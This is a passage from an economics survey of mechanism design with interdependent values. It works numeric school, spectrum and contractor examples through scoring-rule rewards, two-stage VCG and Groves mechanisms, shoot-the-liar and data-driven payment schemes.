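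A flat bonus for matching would also work here, but only because the two states are equally likely. If a had a 10% chance of being good, a parent with good news would still think the other had bad news with probability 0.62, so a matching bonus would lead her to report bad news. The spherical rule pays more for correctly predicting something unlikely, so her expected payment is still higher if she reports truthfully, though only by 0.03δ.

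The rule works for any number of signals, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs. If we treat each set of probabilities as a vector, an agent's average reward is δ times the length of the vector for her true beliefs, times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the one for the beliefs she reports. The cosine is highest when the angle is zero, which happens only if she reports truthfully.

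Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean used bets of this kind in 1985 and 1988, with a more ambitious aim. McLean and Postlewaite explain in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (2003) that these bets break even on average for a truthful agent and lose money on average for a liar. By raising the stakes, a seller can make lying as costly as he likes, and under some further assumptions he can then charge buyers the full value of what they get.

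Different beliefs don't guarantee that such bets exist. Suppose parent 1 might also have mixed news, which leaves her thinking that parent 2 is equally likely to have good or bad news. The district would need a bet that breaks even for a parent with mixed news but loses money for a parent with good or bad news. No such bet exists, because mixed beliefs are halfway between the other two, so the expected result of any bet is halfway between as well. The spherical rule still rewards honesty, since a parent with mixed news earns 0.707δ by telling the truth and 0.665δ by claiming good or bad news. But truthful parents now make a profit, which the district has to fund.

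### The two-stage assignment mechanism

Daddario and colleagues combine scoring-rule rewards with a VCG assignment. Their model is the spectrum problem described earlier, with n firms, n blocks and a finite number of possible states. Besides its signal, each firm privately knows what each block would be worth to it in each state and what interference it would suffer from each placement of its rivals. Firms don't need to know or have beliefs about one another's values. Everybody, including the authority, knows the joint probabilities of states and signals, and an upper limit, M, on every value and interference cost. Each signal a firm might receive must lead it to different beliefs about its rivals' signals.

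Let z_ij be 1 if firm i gets block j and 0 if it does not. The authority wants the assignment that maximises the sum, over all firms i and blocks j, of

[u_ij − Σ c_ij,pq · z_pq] · z_ij.

Here u_ij is the value of block j to firm i, c_ij,pq is the loss i suffers from interference on j when firm p has block q, and Σ adds these losses over all other firms p and other blocks q. u and c are averages over the states, given every firm's signal. The product of z_ij and z_pq makes this a quadratic assignment problem.

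The mechanism has two stages.

1. Each firm reports its signal and receives a reward under the spherical scoring rule. The authority calculates the probability of each state from the reports and publishes these probabilities, but not the reports.
2. Each firm reports its values and interference costs in every state. The authority averages them using the published probabilities, picks the best assignment and charges VCG prices.

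The first stage removes the interdependence. If every firm reports its signal truthfully, the published probabilities contain everything anyone knows about the state. Each firm can then value each block without guessing its rivals' information. The second stage is therefore an ordinary private-value problem, and the mechanism needs no single-crossing condition.

In the school example, suppose school b is worth 0.3 to both agents. School a is worth 1 to agent 1 if it is good and 0 if it is poor. To agent 2, it is worth 0.6 if good and 0.2 if poor. Neither agent knows the other's values.

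| News reported | Published chance that a is good | Value of a to agent 1 | Value of a to agent 2 | Who gets a | Second-stage payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 94% | 0.94 | 0.58 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 pays 0.28 |
| One good, one bad | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 pays 0.10 |
| Both bad | 6% | 0.06 | 0.22 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 pays 0.08 for b |

Without the rewards, agent 1 would hide good news. If agent 2 also has good news, agent 1's lie lowers the published chance from 94% to 50% and the price of a from 0.28 to 0.10, although a is still worth 0.94 to her. If agent 2 has bad news, the lie lowers the published chance to 6% and saves agent 1 the 0.10 she would have paid. In this case she profits only if she also exaggerates a's value to her in the second stage, because otherwise she would get b. Lying gains her 0.15 on average, more than either agent could gain from any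 other lie, so δ must be at least 0.88 to outweigh that gain.

At that scale, the district pays the two parents 1.32 in rewards on average and collects 0.15 in the second stage. The places they receive are worth 0.86 in total, 0.11 more than if the district had assigned them by coin toss. The rewards are transfers, so the money isn't wasted, but few districts would raise that much for such a small improvement.

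### Why a large enough reward is enough

Daddario and colleagues prove in general that some δ deters every lie. Let D be the total change that a firm's lie makes in the probabilities of the states, as in the earlier limit on gains from lying. The proof first limits what the lie can gain in the second stage. No assignment's total value can change by more than (1 + n)nM × D, so neither can the total value of the best one. A truthful firm's VCG payoff is the difference between two such totals, one with the firm and one without it, so it changes by at most twice that amount. A firm that has lied also knows that the published probabilities are wrong and can adjust its second-stage report, which adds at most (1 + n)M × D. Altogether, the lie can gain no more than

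(1 + n)(2n + 1)M × D.

A lie about the signal always lowers the average reward by some positive multiple of δ. With finitely many signals, there are only finitely many possible lies, so the authority can choose δ large enough that the lost reward exceeds the gain from any of them.

This limit is very loose. In the school example, M is 1 and a lie changes the chance that a is good by 44 percentage points whatever the other parent's news, so D is 0.88. The limit on the gain is then 13.2, and covering it takes a δ of about 77, almost ninety times the δ these parents require. The district cannot use the smaller δ because it has to set δ before it knows anyone's values.

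Part of the gap comes from allowing for interference. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) uses an earlier model without interference and limits the gain to 2nM × D, which would bring δ down to about 20. Its mechanism also requires less information, because once the authority has published the probabilities, agents report only each outcome's average value to them, not its value in every state. McLean and Postlewaite think this improves privacy.

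### What exactly is dominant?

Daddario and colleagues call their solution a *sequential dominant strategy* and informally describe truth-telling as dominant "along the equilibrium path of play". That description is right about the second stage but not the first.

If everyone has reported their signals truthfully, a firm does best in the second stage to report its true values, whatever the others report. The others' reports might depend on their signals, which was how a rival could make winning bad news in the second-price auction. That does no harm here because the published probabilities already reflect those signals.

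The formal definition requires truthful reporting in the first stage to be a firm's best choice whatever strategies the other firms use in either stage. But the proof calculates the rewards and the published probabilities from the other firms' true signals, so it covers only the case in which those firms report their signals truthfully.

The claim is false in the school example, so no better proof could close this gap. If agent 2 always reports the opposite of her news, agent 1's truthful report matches only 32% of the time, and agent 1 earns 0.172δ more by lying. When agent 1 has good news, lying also lowers the price of a, so no choice of δ makes telling the truth better for her. If agent 2 always reports good news and the rewards are large, agent 1 does best to always report good news too. The March 2023 draft by Daddario and colleagues and the October 2023 revision contain the same definition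 and essentially the same argument.

McLean and Postlewaite are more cautious about similar mechanisms. They note that in their 2003 auction, everyone reporting a low signal is another equilibrium. In *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design* (2024), they observe that a bidder does best by lying if all the others lie. For the 2015 mechanism, they claim only a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent does best given correct predictions of what the others do.

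The proof also has a smaller gap. It assumes that the other firms report the same values in the second stage whether the first-stage report was true or a lie. But a rival could report high values when the published chance is above 90% and low ones otherwise, so a lie that barely moved the probabilities could change prices a lot. If the authority limits reports to between zero and M, a large enough δ still deters such a lie, but the gain from lying no longer shrinks with D.

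What the argument does establish is as follows.

| What the firm reports | When truth is best | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Values and interference costs, in the second stage | Whatever the others report in that stage | Everyone reported their signals truthfully |
| Its signal, in the first stage | On average over the others' signals | The others report their signals truthfully |

The mechanism as a whole is therefore BIC. It isn't EPIC, because a parent who knew the other's news would always prefer to match it when the rewards are large. But it improves on most BIC mechanisms because it doesn't require shared beliefs about what the objects are worth to anyone, which would be useful in a spectrum sale, where firms guard their business plans.

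Daddario and colleagues don't claim that their strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. That would also require a firm to act optimally after its own lie in the first stage. To work out its best second-stage report then, the firm might need to know its rivals' values, and the model gives it no beliefs about them.

### When small rewards are enough

The authority can provide the rewards more easily if no single agent's lie changes the probabilities much. McLean and Postlewaite measure this effect by an agent's *informational size*. This is the smallest number ε such that, when the others are truthful, the chance of her lie changing the probabilities by more than ε is at most ε. An agent with excellent evidence can be informationally small, because size depends on what her evidence adds to everyone else's.

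With only two parents, good evidence doesn't make either of them informationally small. Even if each parent's information is right 99% of the time, a lie by one turns near certainty into a 50% chance. A third agent makes a big difference. In an example from McLean and Postlewaite's 2003 paper, three wildcatters each run a test that indicates whether a tract holds a large or small amount of oil, and the seller pays a bonus to anyone whose report agrees with the majority. The last column of the table shows how much more likely a truthful report is than a lie to earn the bonus.

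| Accuracy of each test | Informational size of each wildcatter | Truth's advantage in earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 percentage point |
| 80% | 0.37 | 36 points |
| 95% | 0.10 | 81 points |
| 99% | 0.02 | 96 points |

When the tests are 99% accurate, the other two results almost always agree, so a single lie usually has little effect on the estimate and almost certainly forfeits the bonus. A small bonus is therefore enough to get honest reports. When the tests are 55% accurate, a lie still doesn't change the estimate much, but a liar is almost as likely as an honest bidder to be in the majority, so the bonus has to be large. Generally, small rewards are enough if agents' informational size is small compared with how much their beliefs about one another vary with their signals.

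Only the agents' signals need to be correlated. McLean and Postlewaite separate an agent's signal from her personal characteristics, such as a wildcatter's cost of drilling, and use VCG prices to handle those characteristics. This separation avoids the problem of parents who have the same preferences but different mixtures of taste and evidence. Because their evidence differs, they have different expectations about the other parent, and the rewards separate them before anyone's tastes are considered.

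### Why rewards vanish in large markets

When there are many firms, a lie by any one of them matters less. Daddario and colleagues consider a growing market in which signals are independent once the state is known and each signal has the same accuracy for every firm. They compare each firm's report only with that of the next firm on a list, and the last firm's with the first's. As the number of firms, n, grows, the total reward needed to get firms to report truthfully falls faster than any power of 1/n.

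The reason is that a lie matters only if the other reports are almost evenly balanced, which is extremely unlikely with many independent signals. The table assumes two equally likely states and signals that are right 80% of the time. The last column gives, as a multiple of M, the average total reward that would cover the proof's upper bound on the gain from lying.

| Number of firms | Average D from one firm's lie | Total reward |
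|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 115 M |
| 11 | 0.07 | 960 M |
| 21 | 0.006 | 530 M |
| 51 | 0.000005 | 6 M |
| 101 | 0.00000000005 | 0.0005 M |

The total rises at first because there are more firms to pay and the limit on the gain grows roughly with the square of their number. Somewhere between 21 and 51 firms, the total falls below the blocks' maximum combined value. With 101 firms it is negligible, and the second-stage payments will usually cover it.

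These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A firm that helped to draft the net neutrality bill might know things its rivals don't, and it would stay informationally large however many rivals it had. The numbers also depend on there being finitely many states. If the unknown were continuous, such as next year's demand, the estimate would be roughly an average of the reports, and one lie would shift it by about 1/n. Each reward might still be small, but the total for n firms need not vanish. The smaller gap in the proof also matters more here, because small rewards deter lying only if rivals' reported values don't jump with the published probabilities.

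If interference matters, the second stage may also be impractical in markets large enough for the rewards to be negligible. As the number of objects grows, the quadratic assignment problem becomes very hard to solve exactly, and VCG prices give the right incentives only if the authority finds the best assignment, or at least the best within a range fixed in advance. With 51 firms, each firm would also have to report 127,500 interference costs for every state. Without interference, computers can easily solve the assignment problem even for thousands of objects.

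### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about Crémer and McLean's bets is that the stakes can be too large. Suppose the district replaces its rewards in the school example with bets that break even for a truthful parent. If the news is 80% accurate, each parent has to win 0.14 when the reports match and pay 0.29 when they don't, which is affordable. If the news is only 60% accurate, she has to win 0.92 or pay 1.00, and she pays almost half the time. That payment is as large as the most either school could be worth to her, so a cautious parent would refuse to take part. The stakes grow without limit as signals approach independence.

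McLean and Postlewaite reply that their rewards are never negative, so agents don't need large reserves of money. The seller may need them instead, unless the agents are informationally small, which McLean and Postlewaite don't claim is always the case.

A more basic objection is that the designer must know how signals and states are related. Suppose the district sets its rewards for news that is 80% accurate, but the news is only 60% accurate. A truthful report still earns more than a lie, but by only 0.019δ instead of 0.172δ, which may not be enough to keep parents truthful. Even if they are truthful, the district will publish a 94% chance that a is good when the correct figure is 69%. The district would have little basis for estimating the accuracy of parents' news about a new school.

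McLean and Postlewaite's *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design* (2025) drops this assumption for the sale of a single object to many bidders. Each bidder reports a good or bad signal, and only those who agree with the majority go on to the next stage. The seller then usually holds a second-price auction among them, but occasionally gives the object to one of them at random for free. Neither the seller nor the bidders need to know exactly how accurate anyone's signal is, as long as they all know a minimum accuracy.

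The free object replaces the scoring rule. As the number of bidders n grows, a bidder's chance of getting the free object falls only in proportion to 1/n. But her potential gain from lying in the auction falls exponentially, unless her private value for the object is close to the maximum. So with enough bidders, reporting truthfully is best for nearly all of them if the others are truthful and nobody makes a dominated bid. The seller's revenue comes close to the most that anybody would pay.

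The result needs fairly accurate signals. If the shared part of bidders' values is three times as high in one state as in the other, the proof requires every signal to be right more than 75% of the time. The states must also be about equally likely, for the same reason that a matching bonus failed when *a* was probably poor. The result covers only one object, so it doesn't yet help an authority that has several to assign.

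Collusion is a harder problem, because the rewards encourage it. If the two parents agree to always report good news, each collects 0.905δ every time instead of 0.752δ on average, and the district learns nothing. They don't need to trust each other, because once one of them always reports good news, the other does best by doing the same.

Zame (2006), in *Information and Markets*, illustrates the danger with at least three sellers who all know whether their cars are high or low quality. If at least half of the sellers report high quality, they receive 4.5 per car and the others receive 4.4. If fewer than half report high quality, they receive 1.4 and the others receive 1.5. A seller who lies alone loses 0.1. But if all of them report high quality when the cars are low quality, each receives 4.5 instead of 1.5, and none gains by changing her report.

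McLean and Postlewaite suggest that a designer could remove such equilibria by letting agents report more than their signals. Other economists have done this for similar problems, but McLean and Postlewaite don't construct such a mechanism. Even that would probably not stop agents who can make binding agreements. The authority might do better to tie the rewards to something agents cannot fake, such as whether the bill eventually passes.

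McLean and Postlewaite have some sympathy with critics who think real agents could never report everything they know in the form such mechanisms require, and they suggest a more natural version for auctions. Before bidding, each bidder forecasts the highest bid anyone else will make. The auctioneer publishes the forecasts and later pays those whose forecasts were close. A bidder with good news about the object will forecast high bids, so the forecasts may reveal what everyone knows without anyone reporting a signal. Bidders might shade their forecasts to influence the auction, but informationally small bidders would gain little by it, and a modest prize for accuracy would outweigh that gain.

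## Does it help to settle payments after results are seen?

Payments can depend on later events, such as the fate of the net neutrality bill, and also on what agents learn from their own objects. After agent 1's child has spent a year at school a, agent 1 knows how much she values the place. That value depends partly on agent 2's signal, so it gives the district new evidence about that signal. In *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2004) shows that using such evidence can achieve full utilitarian efficiency even when signals are independent and multidimensional, the case in which ordinary mechanisms generally fail.

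The mechanism, known as the generalised two-stage Groves mechanism, works as follows.

1. Each agent reports her signal, and the district chooses the assignment that is efficient according to the reports.
2. Each agent experiences her object and reports what it has turned out to be worth to her. The district then pays each agent the sum of the payoffs that the others report.

An agent ends up with her own payoff plus everyone else's, which is the total value of the assignment. She therefore wants the district to choose the assignment with the highest total, and it will do so if she tells the truth.

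### Why truth is best in the first stage

Let W(x; s, t) be the total value of assignment x when the agent's true signal is s and the others' true signals are t. Suppose the others are truthful in both stages. If she reports s′, the district chooses the assignment x(s′, t), and she ends up with

W(x(s′, t); s, t).

Her report affects which assignment the district chooses, but not what the others experience under a given assignment, which depends on the true signals. By definition, x(s, t) has the highest total value when the true signals are s and t, so she cannot gain by lying. The mechanism is therefore ex post incentive compatible (EPIC). The argument does not require single crossing, and it holds for signals with any number of dimensions and any distribution.

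In the running example, school b is counted as worth zero to both parents. At (0.9, 0.5), school a is worth 0.40 to agent 1 and 0.20 to agent 2. If both are truthful, agent 1 gets a and has a payoff of 0.40. Reporting 0.51, which was profitable under naive VCG, still leaves her with 0.40. If she reports less than 0.5, agent 2 gets a and finds it worth 0.20, so agent 1 receives only 0.20.

Mezzetti's mechanism also solves the problem of parents who have the same preferences but should get different schools. In the earlier taste-and-evidence example, no price worked for all four of agent 1's possible signals. Her payoffs under this mechanism are as follows.

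| Agent 1's taste and evidence | Her total if she gets a | Her total if agent 2 gets a | Who should get a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.10 | −0.05 | Agent 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.25 | Agent 2 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.20 | −0.05 | Agent 1 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Agent 2 |

When agent 1 gives up a, what she receives depends on her own true evidence, because that evidence affects how much agent 2 likes the school. An ordinary price would not vary with her evidence.

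Settling payments after results are seen also works for the wildcatters who violated single crossing. With 1.2 units of oil in the ground, wildcatter 1 would make 1.4 from drilling and her rival would make 1.6. With 0.8 units, they would make 0.6 and 0.4. If wildcatter 1 receives whatever her rival makes from drilling, she prefers to give up the field when it holds 1.2 units and keep it when it holds 0.8, as efficiency requires.

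These results are consistent with the earlier impossibility theorems, which cover mechanisms that settle payments before anyone has experienced an object. A designer can lose a great deal by settling early when values are interdependent, but loses nothing when they are private, because an agent then learns nothing from her own payoff about what others know. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti 2003), the working paper behind the 2004 article, therefore restates the revelation principle. Designers can still limit themselves to direct mechanisms, but agents must report their signals first and their payoffs later.

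Payoffs don't have to reveal anyone's signal exactly. If luck also affects how well a school suits a child, good and bad luck cancel out in the average payment, so the mechanism still works as long as parents care only about averages.

The mechanism also encourages agents to gather the right amount of information. A parent who receives the total value will visit school a in advance exactly when the visit is worth more to the two families together than it costs her. Mezzetti contrasts this with a 2002 result by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki, who showed that ordinary efficient mechanisms lead agents to gather too much or too little information.

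### What the mechanism costs

With n agents, the district pays out n − 1 times the total value of the assignment. In the school example, this comes to 0.083 on average. To recover the money, the district can charge each agent an amount that depends only on the others' reports, which leaves her incentives unchanged. Mezzetti suggests charging her the highest total payoff the others could have had under any assignment and any signal of hers. The district then never loses money.

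This charge can make an agent pay for an object that nobody else wanted. At (0.9, 0.5), agent 1 pays 0.25 for school a. Agent 2 receives 0.40, which is agent 1's payoff, but is charged 0.65, which is what agent 1's payoff would have been if agent 2's signal had been 1. She therefore pays a net 0.25 for b.

Mezzetti also shows how to balance the budget, so that the agents' payments add up to zero. This requires charges that are independent of an agent's own report only on average, so truth-telling is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) but no longer EPIC. The budget balances only if everyone is truthful.

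Truth-telling is not a dominant strategy in any of these versions. Suppose agent 1's signal is 0.5, and agent 2's is 0.1 but she reports 0.6. If agent 1 is truthful, agent 2 gets object a and finds it worth 0.40 less than object b, and agent 1 has to pay that 0.40. If agent 1 reports 0.7 instead, agent 1 gets object a and loses only 0.20. Agent 1's lie is fairly benign because, as long as the others report their payoffs honestly, each agent ends up with the true total payoff minus a charge she cannot affect, so a lie can benefit her only if it leads to a better assignment.

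### Why tell the truth in the second stage?

In the second stage of Mezzetti's mechanism, an agent's report about her own payoff has no effect on what she pays or receives, so she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this a major weakness because Mezzetti has to assume that agents report truthfully in that stage.

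The indifference matters because the report affects how much other people are paid. If agent 1 gets school a and finds it worth 0.40, she can misreport that value without changing her own payoff. She can report 0.60 as a favour to agent 2, who then receives an extra 0.20 from the district, or report zero if she dislikes agent 2.

Mezzetti argues that an agent's expected payment must not depend on her payoff report, or she would not want to reveal her true payoff. Nath and Zoeter modify the payments to make truthful reporting strictly best in equilibrium. A simple fine can achieve this. The district can use the first-stage reports to predict what *a* should be worth to the parent who gets it, then fine her the square of the difference between this prediction and the payoff she reports. If everyone was truthful in the first stage, the prediction is correct, so she avoids the fine only by reporting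 her true payoff.

If someone lied in the first stage, however, the fine can discourage truthful reporting in the second. Suppose the signals are (0.5, 0.9), so that agent 2 gets a and finds it worth 0.40. If agent 1 reported 0.8 instead of 0.5, the district expects agent 2 to report 0.55. Agent 2 can truthfully report 0.40 and pay a fine of about 0.02, or report 0.55 and pay no fine. If agent 2 reports 0.55, agent 1 receives 0.55 instead of 0.40 and so gains from having lied.

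In the school example, no other formula could avoid this. By the second stage, agent 2 has already had her year at the school and only money is left to decide, so the report that brings her the most money is the same whatever she experienced. The district can make that report the truthful one if nobody has lied, or it can make her indifferent, but it cannot make her strictly prefer the truth both when agent 1 has lied and when agent 1 has been truthful. With more agents, the district might compare several people's experiences of the same thing.

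Whether this is a serious objection depends on the equilibrium concept. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) extends Nath and Zoeter's approach to repeated decisions and uses ex post Nash equilibrium, which requires agents to respond optimally when everyone follows the equilibrium, but not after someone has departed from it. Mezzetti uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires optimal responses after a departure too, and his agents meet that further requirement only because they are indifferent. A designer must therefore choose between relying on indifferent agents to be honest and relying on agents to expose a lie at some cost to themselves.

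### Will people agree to take part?

A seller can usually refuse to sell. Suppose a seller with signal s1 owns an object that a buyer with signal s2 might want. It is worth s1 + 0.5·s2 to the seller and s2 + 0.5·s1 to the buyer, with independent, uniform signals, so they should trade whenever the buyer's signal is higher. Trade is voluntary if neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever their signal. With ordinary mechanisms and a balanced budget, efficient trade is voluntary only if there is one price at which every possible seller and buyer would agree to trade, as Karsten Fieseler, Thomas Kittsteiner and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2003, and no such price exists in this example.

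Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, show that the two-stage Groves mechanism doesn't help. It never achieves voluntary trade in examples of this kind, whatever weights below 1 the seller and buyer give each other's signals. Mezzetti's general condition for participation shows how far it falls short with weights of 0.5:

- The mechanism gives the total value to both agents, but that value exists only once. It therefore has to recover the average total value, 0.83, through charges.
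- A seller with a signal of 1 keeps the object whether or not she takes part. She gains nothing from the mechanism, so she will not accept any charge.
- A buyer with a signal of 0 never gets the object, but she receives the seller's payoff, which averages 0.50. She will therefore accept a charge of up to 0.50.

An agent's average charge cannot depend on her own signal, so the mechanism can collect at most 0.50 and falls short by 0.33. The trade adds only 0.08 to total value on average, so nobody would want to cover the shortfall.

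Mezzetti's working paper contains another two-stage mechanism, called "shoot the liar". The designer uses agents' reported payoffs to detect lies, instead of paying agents one another's payoffs. In the trading example, he can set the price halfway between the two computed values and require no payment if there is no trade. If the signals are 0.4 and 0.8, the object is worth 0.80 to the seller and 1.00 to the buyer, so the price is 0.90. A seller who reports 0.6 instead of 0.4 raises the price to 1.05. But the designer then expects the buyer to value the object at 1.10, and when the buyer reports 1.00, he fines the seller.

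A buyer who understates her signal to get a lower price also takes a risk. If the seller's signal is higher than the one she reported, the seller keeps the object, finds that it is worth more than expected, and exposes the lie. A fine of 1 is enough to make honest reporting best on average for both. They trade exactly when they should, and neither expects to lose by taking part. The fine must go to a third party, because a trader who could collect it would have a reason to accuse the other falsely.

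However, a lie can be detected only if an outcome occurs that would reveal it. Suppose the buyer gives the seller's signal more weight than the seller gives the buyer's. Buyers with high signals then trade whatever the seller's signal, so the seller never keeps the object and never finds out that such a buyer has understated her signal. The designer must therefore charge all these buyers the same average price, which may be too low for the sellers. This fits what Kunimoto and Zhang report in *Efficient bilateral trade*. Both two-stage mechanisms achieve efficient, voluntary trade when only one side has private information, and shoot-the-liar sometimes achieves it when both sides do.

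In their 2020 draft, Kunimoto and Zhang use a related mechanism that also involves no payments unless trade occurs, and find that it works unless the buyer's weight is too high relative to the seller's. The published version, Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), proposes an "approximate shoot-the-liar" mechanism that achieves approximately efficient, voluntary trade under a condition on how the two values depend on the signals. It also identifies when trade can be exactly efficient.

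Both mechanisms work only if agents learn what their objects are worth before the payments are final. Kunimoto and Zhang compare this to a tenure-track contract, under which a university learns how good an academic is before it improves the terms. They contrast it with a work of art whose value to its owner depends on how much other people appreciate it. She may never learn that value by owning the work. Parents who choose a school are in between. They learn a lot within a year but may not know for a decade whether they chose well, and few could put a figure on the school's value to them.

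### Data instead of reported payoffs

In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2025) avoid the second round of reports. In their model, each agent has private preferences and a private signal about a common state of the world, and values are interdependent because the signals bear on that state. After the assignment, the designer estimates the state from data. The designer uses this estimate and the preferences agents reported at the start to calculate what each agent's object was worth to them, and bases VCG payments on those values.

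In the previous section's example where the parents' news about school a is right 80% of the time, school b is worth 0.3 to both parents. School a is worth 1 to agent 1 if it is good and 0 if it is poor, while agent 2 values it at 0.6 if it is good and 0.2 if it is poor. If an inspection later shows whether school a is good, the district can charge each parent the highest value the other could have had in the true state, minus the value the other actually gets.

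| | School a turns out good | School a turns out poor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has a | Agent 1 pays 0.30 | Agent 2 pays 0.30 |
| Agent 2 has a | Agent 2 pays 0.70 | Agent 1 pays 0.10 |

Agent 1 can no longer lower the price of a by hiding good news, because her payment depends only on who has a and how it turned out. Hiding it can affect only the assignment, and the payments make the efficient assignment the best one for her. The district collects 0.24 on average. With scoring-rule rewards, it had to pay out 1.32 and collected only 0.15.

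Truth-telling here is a *posterior equilibrium*, meaning that no agent would want to change her report after learning everyone else's reports but not the state. She judges each possible report by its average result, given all the signals. If the others are truthful, their reports reveal everything they know, so the requirement is the same as EPIC with uncertain values replaced by their averages. An agent may still regret the outcome once she learns the state. For instance, if *a* turns out to be good after both parents had bad news, agent 2 pays 0.70 for a school worth 0.60 to her.

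Bergemann and colleagues prove that the mechanism is exactly efficient in posterior equilibrium in two cases. The first is when the data reveal the state completely. The second is when the estimate may be wrong but is right on average (unbiased), and every agent's value is an affine function of it (a constant plus a multiple of the estimate). Errors in the estimate then cancel out in the average payment. For example, if agent 2 values school a at 0.2 plus half its quality, an estimate that is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low leaves her calculated value correct on average.

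If agent 2's value is instead the square of the school's quality, the same errors overstate it by 0.1², or 0.01, on average. Agent 1 receives credit for that extra 0.01 if agent 2 gets school a, so she may lie to give up the school even when it is worth slightly more to her than to agent 2. She can gain at most 0.01 by doing so.

For such cases, Bergemann and colleagues show that a consistent estimator, one that approaches the true state as data accumulate, makes the mechanism approximately efficient, and they give bounds on how quickly it approaches exact efficiency. The VCG formula gives a simple bound of this kind. Suppose that an error of e in the estimate changes any agent's calculated value by at most L × e. The others' total is then wrong by at most (n − 1)L times the average size of the error. A lie can gain at most twice that, because the error might make the lie look too good and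 the truth look too bad:

2(n − 1)L × average error.

If the estimate is an average of m independent ratings, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so a district needs four times as many ratings to halve the bound. When values curve smoothly, as in the example of the square, the errors mostly cancel, so the gain from lying shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m.

Agents must not be able to manipulate the data. For example, a parent who expects to pay more if school a turns out well should not rate it. One agent's information must also affect another's value only through the state that the data reveal. If agent 1's taste for a also affected what a was worth to agent 2, and no later data revealed that taste, agent 2's calculated value would again depend on agent 1's report, as in naive VCG.

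Bergemann and colleagues apply the mechanism to digital advertising auctions and AI shopping assistants, where users' behaviour after the assignment provides the data. They also consider procurement auctions followed by a consumer market, where the suppliers generate the data when they compete on price.

### Reassigning tasks that fail

When the objects are tasks, the authority may be able to see the results and even change the assignment in response. Ghoneim and Rintanen, in *Reassignment-Based Strategy-Proof Mechanism for Interdependent Task Allocation with Private Costs*, study a company that has to assign a sequence of tasks to contractors. Each contractor privately knows which tasks it can do and at what cost. If a contractor claims a task it cannot do, that task fails and no later task that depends on it can start. The value of one contractor's assignment therefore depends on whether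 the others told the truth about their abilities.

In one example, a company improves a piece of land for sale, and each completed task adds 10 to the price. Contractor 2 falsely claims that it can do tasks 1 and 3.

| Task | Contractor 1's cost | Contractor 2's claimed cost | Contractor 2's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Cannot do it |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Cannot do it |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
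| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The company gives each task to the contractor that reports the lower cost, so task 3 goes to contractor 2, and work stops when contractor 2 fails at it. If the company pays only for finished tasks, contractor 1 loses its chance to earn anything from task 5. It may do better to report a cost of only 4 for task 3, so that it gets the task and keeps the project going. If the company also pays for tasks that never started, contractor 1 may instead profit from making the project fail by reporting a cost of 6 for task 1, which then goes to contractor 2. The company could remove both incentives to misreport only if its payment for unfinished tasks matched contractor 1's true costs, which it does not know. Ghoneim and Rintanen conclude that no efficient mechanism with a single round of assignment is strategy-proof.

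Strategy-proofness here means ex post strategy-proofness (ESP), in which reporting truthfully is best whatever the others report, not just on average over what they might know.

They solve this by giving a failed task to the contractor with the next-lowest reported cost and carrying on. They assume the company can see each failure and who caused it, so Mezzetti's second round of reports is unnecessary. A contractor that causes a failure receives nothing. For each task it completes, any other contractor effectively receives the lowest cost reported by a rival that has not failed at that task, or the full 10 if there is no such rival.

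With reassignment, contractor 1 no longer gains by lying to rescue the project. If it is truthful, it does tasks 1, 3 and 5. It receives 5, 10 and 8 for them and its costs are 13, so its profit is 10. If it instead reports a cost of 4 for task 3, contractor 2 never has to reveal that it cannot do the task, so contractor 1 receives only 5 for it and its profit falls to 5.

Ghoneim and Rintanen claim that the mechanism is strategy-proof, but their example shows that it is not. If contractor 1 falsely reports a cost of 6 for task 1, the company gives the task first to contractor 2, which fails, and then to contractor 1. Because contractor 2 has failed, the company ignores its claim of 5 and pays contractor 1 the full 10. Contractor 1's profit rises from 10 to 15. The proof assumes that a lie about costs cannot change which rival claims the company uses to set payments if the same tasks are eventually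 completed. The company could prevent this lie by continuing to use claims that have proved false, but it would then pay contractor 1 only 5 for task 3, less than contractor 1's cost of 6.

A weaker result holds when no task costs a contractor more than the company's reward for it. Telling the truth is then best whatever costs the rivals report, as long as they are honest about which tasks they can do. This is more than EPIC guarantees, but it does not cover the false claims of ability that made the contractors' values interdependent.

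The model also excludes accidents, in which an honest, able contractor fails at a task, and contractors that can do either of two tasks but not both. Suppose only contractor 1 can start two projects, at a cost of 4 for the first and 2 for the second, but it has time for just one. Only contractor 2 can finish them, at a cost of 1 for the first and 7 for the second. Each task is again worth 10 to the company, so after costs the first project is worth 15 and the second 11. But if the company pays 10 for each task, contractor 1 makes 6 on the first project and 8 on the second, so it will hide its ability to start the first. To prevent this, the company would have to pay it more than 10. Ghoneim and Rintanen show that truthful reporting, even in the EPIC sense, would then cost the company more than the two tasks are worth.

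## How much value can be guaranteed if exact efficiency is given up?

When efficiency and ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) conflict, a designer who can use payments can keep EPIC and accept some loss of value. Computer scientists who study auctions have tried to limit that loss by looking for mechanisms that guarantee the largest possible share of the best total value at every set of signals. A mechanism that guarantees at least a quarter is a 4-approximation. If a mechanism uses lotteries, the share is averaged over the lottery but not over the signals, so nobody needs to know how likely the signals are.

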